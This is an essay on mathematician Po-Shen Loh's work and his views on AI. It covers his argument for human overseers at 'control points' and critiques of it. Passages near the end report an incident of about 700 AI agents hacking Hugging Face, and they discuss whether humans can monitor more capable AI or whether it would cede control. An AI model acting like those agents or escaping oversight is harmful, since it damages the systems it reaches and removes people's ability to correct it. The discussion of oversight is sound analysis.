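Loh presents NOVID and LIVE as solutions to the same kind of problem. The abstract for Caltech's *Charles R. dePrima Memorial Lecture in Mathematics* describes ordinary contact tracing as suffering from "incentive misalignment" and LIVE as having a "unique incentive alignment structure". Loh tries to design both so that people help others by acting in their own interest. A NOVID user who avoids infection also avoids passing it on, and a teenager who wants to become a better speaker teaches younger students mathematics.

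The Expii website fits the principle more loosely. People who write explanations may understand the subject better afterward, but they get no other obvious reward, and most visitors can use the site without contributing.

The principle works best when everyone whose help is needed gets something in return. NOVID depended on reports from people who were already infected, for whom its warnings came too late. LIVE's paying students and paid staff all get something in return, which may be one reason it has lasted. Students in the free classes give the instructors an audience to practice on but bring in no tuition, so their places depend on donations and on Loh's willingness to give away some of the profits.

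## How he came to speak publicly about AI

### From contact tracing to ChatGPT

Loh was already a touring speaker when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the summer of 2021 he gave 60 outdoor talks in 40 cities about creativity and his approach to contact tracing, and the next summer he toured again to talk about LIVE. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Math genius models how to be more human* (2023) places his turn to AI in March 2023.

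At first Loh and his mathematical friends found ChatGPT funny. An early version ranked one-fourth above one-third because 4 is bigger than 3. In March he gave the keynote at Minnesota's state mathematics tournament and showed students how quickly ChatGPT could write a college application essay. Then, on March 14, OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-4. Loh asked it for the prime factors of 899, and without a hint it used 899 = 30² − 1² to get 29 × 31. "What I felt was fear," he told the Star Tribune. Three weeks later he set off from Berkeley on a tour about ChatGPT.

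His talk, "How to Survive the ChatGPT Invasion", included a problem that ChatGPT got wrong. According to Cohen, Loh asked it for the largest fraction below 1/2 whose numerator and denominator are whole numbers no greater than 10,000. The answer is 4,999/9,999, but ChatGPT answered with nonsense and apologized. Loh told students that it always produces the most obvious next word, while an inventor may need a non-obvious one.

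In a talk to 300 students and parents, reported in The Wildcat Tribune's *How to survive the ChatGPT invasion*, Loh also told his audience to get better at understanding people. He advised them to look for "pain points", the places where other people's lives are difficult, because the money they would earn would come from other people. He has kept this advice ever since, though his claim that AI struggles with unfamiliar problems lasted about a year.

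### Four olympiad problems out of six

In February 2024 Loh joined the advisory committee of the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, a $10 million fund to encourage a publicly shared AI model that could win IMO gold. By then he had questioned ChatGPT live in more than 100 talks, on topics the audience proposed. He rated it as a strong high school student that sometimes stuck to its mistakes in ways a person would not, according to Opdyke, in *Loh Appointed to Advisory Committee of $10M AIMO Prize*. He expected the next big breakthrough to come from "solidifying the concept of proof". In Hong Kong that year he put ChatGPT level with the top 0.1 percent of the secondary school students he had taught, but said it still could not brainstorm creative solutions to unfamiliar problems, as Ma reports in *ChatGPT’s great at maths?*

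On July 25, 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that two of its systems had together solved four of that year's six IMO problems, the standard of a silver medalist. One of the systems, AlphaProof, works with formal proofs, which a computer can check step by step, so Loh had guessed the approach correctly.

He considered this result different from high marks on standardized tests. As head coach he had attended the meetings that choose the IMO problems, where coaches search obscure old contests and reject any proposal that resembles an earlier question, so an AI system could not pass such an exam by remembering answers. Skeptics replied that familiar methods and a great deal of computation can still solve new problems. Both problems the systems failed to solve were in combinatorics, Loh's own field.

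By 2025 Loh no longer believed that machines cannot be creative. He said AI had solved more of the 2024 problems than he could, according to WhatJobs' *AI Creativity Raises Questions About the Future of Human Thinking*. Braverman (2026) notes in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that AI has since moved from school contests to the most famous open problems in mathematics, and has proved results including the generalized Riemann hypothesis. A free talk by Loh in April 2026, *AI Or Us?*, was advertised with the question of what people can do if machines outcompete the best of them.

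### The tour and the classrooms

When Cohen met him in May 2023, Loh was planning 124 lectures in 65 cities before the next school year. He carried 170 pounds of speakers and cables in four bags, and after one talk in New York he slept in his rental car at a rest stop before a 6 a.m. flight. He visited 100 cities and spoke to 250 audiences that year, according to *Future Proofing Our Children*, an announcement from PIMS, a Canadian mathematics institute. He has kept up that pace since. The abstract for a talk at UBC Mathematics calls this the highest-density speaking tour a professor has ever made, a claim that seems hard to verify.

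Tickets for his 2023 talk in Minneapolis cost $3.13, mainly so he could predict the size of the crowd. But he has a commercial interest in the subject. His company sells LIVE classes that teach the skills he recommends. *Many lenses, one focus*, on his website, offers strategic guidance to organizations and describes his conference keynotes.

Loh also works as a substitute teacher in schools he visits. YesPress' *The Substitute Teacher Who Saw the Future* describes a fourth-grade class in a poor part of rural South Carolina, where he introduced himself as "Mr. Poe". The children had no phones and made up their own games. They shouted the answer to his first puzzle before he had finished writing it, then debated ideas with one another for twenty minutes. Loh called it one of the best classes he had ever taught.

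He concluded that rural schools have a lot of unnoticed talent, and he has a plan to connect it to jobs. High school students from different countries would teach younger children in pairs, as LIVE's instructors do, and come to trust each other. Years later, one who had started a company in a rich country might hire a former partner in Rwanda or Ethiopia. Loh says both would gain if they split the difference between the two countries' wages. One lively class is not enough evidence of how common talented students are in rural schools, and the plan depends on the teenage partners still wanting to work together as adults.

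### Unfamiliar problems and thoughtful people

Loh's advice to schools has changed less than his reasons for it. In 2023 he wanted students to practice unfamiliar problems because AI was bad at them. Now that AI is good at them, he compares a student who has AI write an essay to someone who drives a mile for exercise, because the essay matters less than the thinking that goes into it. He adds that people who lose the habit of thinking cannot judge whether to trust an AI's answer and are easier for anyone with an agenda to deceive. He also worries that a few companies make most of the large models, which narrows the range of views people hear.

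He wants students to work on these problems in groups, partly so that they learn to share unfinished ideas. He told Prothero that in a meeting of five people, someone who waits for a complete solution contributes nothing. Carnegie Mellon University's *A New Equation* (2026) says mathematics suits this practice because it is a "sandbox" where students can test their own ideas without real-world consequences.

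Loh hopes such an education will produce "thoughtful" people, a word he often spells "Thought Full". He means people who care about others and think independently. He wants both qualities because a clever person who cares about nobody makes a bad partner, and a kind person who can't think is easy to mislead. Without thoughtful people, he warns, society could drift toward the world of the film *WALL-E*, where isolated humans depend on machines for everything.

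He accepts AI for extra practice, as long as schools do not cut human teachers to pay for it. He told Prothero in 2025 that teaching was one of the few jobs he knew would survive, because "nobody will send their kid to a school patrolled by robots." He expected the shortage of teachers to become a surplus. Parents may well insist on an adult in the room, but that adult could be a supervisor while software does the teaching. Loh's stronger argument is that students need to be around other people to learn to work with them.

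### Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Maths face à l'IA* (2026), an article on the small French news site Actu Alt Plus, reports that the company put the effort at 880,000 agent-hours in 88 hours, the equivalent of 10,000 AI agents working without a break.

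Eleven days later Loh published his longest argument about AI, *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (Loh, 2026). It appeared on his website and as a guest post on the blog of the Fields medallist Terence Tao, who added only a note about where it came from. Loh wrote the prose himself, but had the AI tool Claude Code design the web page and write some of its headings and summaries.

Loh's essay begins with open letters in which mathematicians tried to protect and guide their profession. The Leiden Declaration had more than 4,000 signatures, Math and AI had more than 7,000, and a letter against an event called the Caltech Mathathon had more than 2,000. Some economists and technologists answered that mathematicians should adapt and give up control. Loh knew two of these economists, Tyler Cowen and Joshua Gans, from his pandemic work, and both had responded before his essay appeared.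 Cowen strongly disagreed with the letters but rejected "the most cynical interpretations" of them, while Gans saw "a loss of control from incumbents in a scientific field".

Loh thought their objections showed that the letters had not made it clear enough that mathematicians wanted to serve everyone. He proposes that every profession that wants to stay under human leadership publicly adopt one axiom: "We (humans) should help humanity flourish." A profession that adopts it has to be willing to change for other people's benefit. Loh knows that some people reject the axiom, and some have called him a speciesist for it. He asks those who build AI to say openly whether they would consider it a catastrophe if other intelligences replaced humans.

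He then observes that no intelligent species has ever let a much less capable one decide its future. Loh credits Stuart Russell, Nick Bostrom and Richard Ngo, who have written about the risks of advanced AI, with similar observations. He also quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose only good example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. This example doesn't contradict Loh's observation, because mother and baby belong to the same species and evolution gave her strong reasons to respond.

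The observation is weaker evidence than "zero examples" suggests, because few species could have made such a choice and none of them was designed by the species it might have served. But Loh needs to show only that people should not count on a far more capable AI to leave them in charge.

In his argument about work, Loh contrasts AI with older software, which followed instructions that people wrote. Even the developers of today's most advanced AI cannot read its reasons from its artificial neurons. As an example of the damage AI can do, he cites an incident in which about 700 AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models. He therefore wants a human expert at every control point, meaning any place in an industry where people can either leave a decision to AI or make it themselves. His examples include banking and drinking water.

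As AI spreads, control points multiply, and Loh predicts there will soon be more of these skilled jobs than people who can do them. He expects that posts without an expert will fail, and that AI companies will then have to slow down to the pace of the available overseers, either by choice or because disasters force them to. Loh compares this to driving, where going faster than you can run is fine as long as you can still steer.

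For mathematics, this means people committed to humanity must still decide where research goes, even if AI does all of it better. They can do that only if a community of mathematicians survives to train them.

### Empty posts and outmatched overseers

The weakest step in the argument is from needing overseers to having jobs for them. A job exists only if somebody pays for it. Suppose an overseer costs a company $150,000 a year and removes a 1 percent yearly risk of a failure that would cost the company $5 million and the public another $50 million. The overseer would prevent an average of $50,000 a year in losses to the company, which is less than the overseer costs, so the company leaves the post empty. The overseer would have been worth $550,000 a year if the public's losses were counted too.

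Loh answers that unfilled expert posts lead to disasters, which force AI development to slow. This could happen, but the company that leaves a post empty is often not the one developing the AI, and the people harmed may be neither company's customers. Liability rules or a legal duty to employ an expert would give companies a reason to fill these posts. Publicly declaring an axiom would work only if companies acted on it against their own interest. Loh designed NOVID and LIVE to avoid relying on such altruism.

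The predicted shortage also depends on how many control points one person can watch. If AI could do most of the watching, a few experts might be enough. According to Actu Alt Plus, Loh replies that adding another AI does not help, because the problem is whether to trust AI at all. That is a good reason to avoid relying on one powerful system to check another. It is less convincing against a mixed arrangement, in which a weaker but better-understood model flags suspicious actions for a person to examine. The research group Redwood, whose papers Loh lists among the closest precedents for his argument, has tested such arrangements.

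Even a fully staffed control point may not work if the AI is much more capable than the person in charge. An engineer who must approve an AI's plan for a city's water supply may not be able to tell a good plan from a subtly bad one. Such a plan is harder to check than a formal proof, which a computer can verify, or the factors of 899, which anyone can confirm by multiplying 29 by 31. Loh has also observed that a species never surrenders control to a less capable one, and by the same reasoning a more capable AI would not surrender it to a human inspector. His remedy is to keep AI from getting that far ahead, so the slowdown has to come early. If it comes only after disasters, the AI may already be too capable for its overseers to check.

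The essay's prediction about jobs also reverses Loh's earlier view. In 2023 he feared for people's jobs, and in 2025 he could name few that would survive. In the YesPress interview he wished good luck to "everyone who wanted a stable life", because AI was going to take it away, and he expected humanoid robots to replace factory workers too. Both views can hold if old jobs disappear while oversight jobs appear, but displaced workers would then need years of training to become experts. The French article fairly calls his forecast a bet.

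Other writers on the future of work are more cautious. In a keynote published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said he expects jobs to change radically, but doesn't expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves. Neither view implies a shortage of people to do the work that remains.

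Other mathematicians have defended their profession on different grounds. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want mathematicians to care less about who proved what first and more about understanding, judgment and communication. Braverman wants mathematicians to decide what should happen to mathematics, and objects to asking what will happen because that question makes them spectators. Loh's argument would lose much of its force if AI became completely trustworthy, while these would still hold, but his gives people outside mathematics a more direct reason to care whether mathematicians remain.

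### After the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Loh said in Yicai Global's *All Sectors Must Explain Their Existence and Value to Society*, published a week later, that he was not surprised. Once AI had reached silver-medal level at the IMO, he thought it was only a matter of time before AI moved on to research.

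He had downloaded the proof immediately but not read it line by line. He believed it was correct because other mathematicians had done many calculations to verify it. This is a small example of the oversight he wants, and it depended on a community of experts he trusted.

Loh also nearly accepted the economists' point. He said society paid mathematicians partly because only a few trained people could solve certain very hard problems. If AI solves them better, mathematicians have to find something else to offer. He added that many of them dislike the prospect of doing research by asking an AI one question after another, because they may lose the joy of exploring mathematics themselves.
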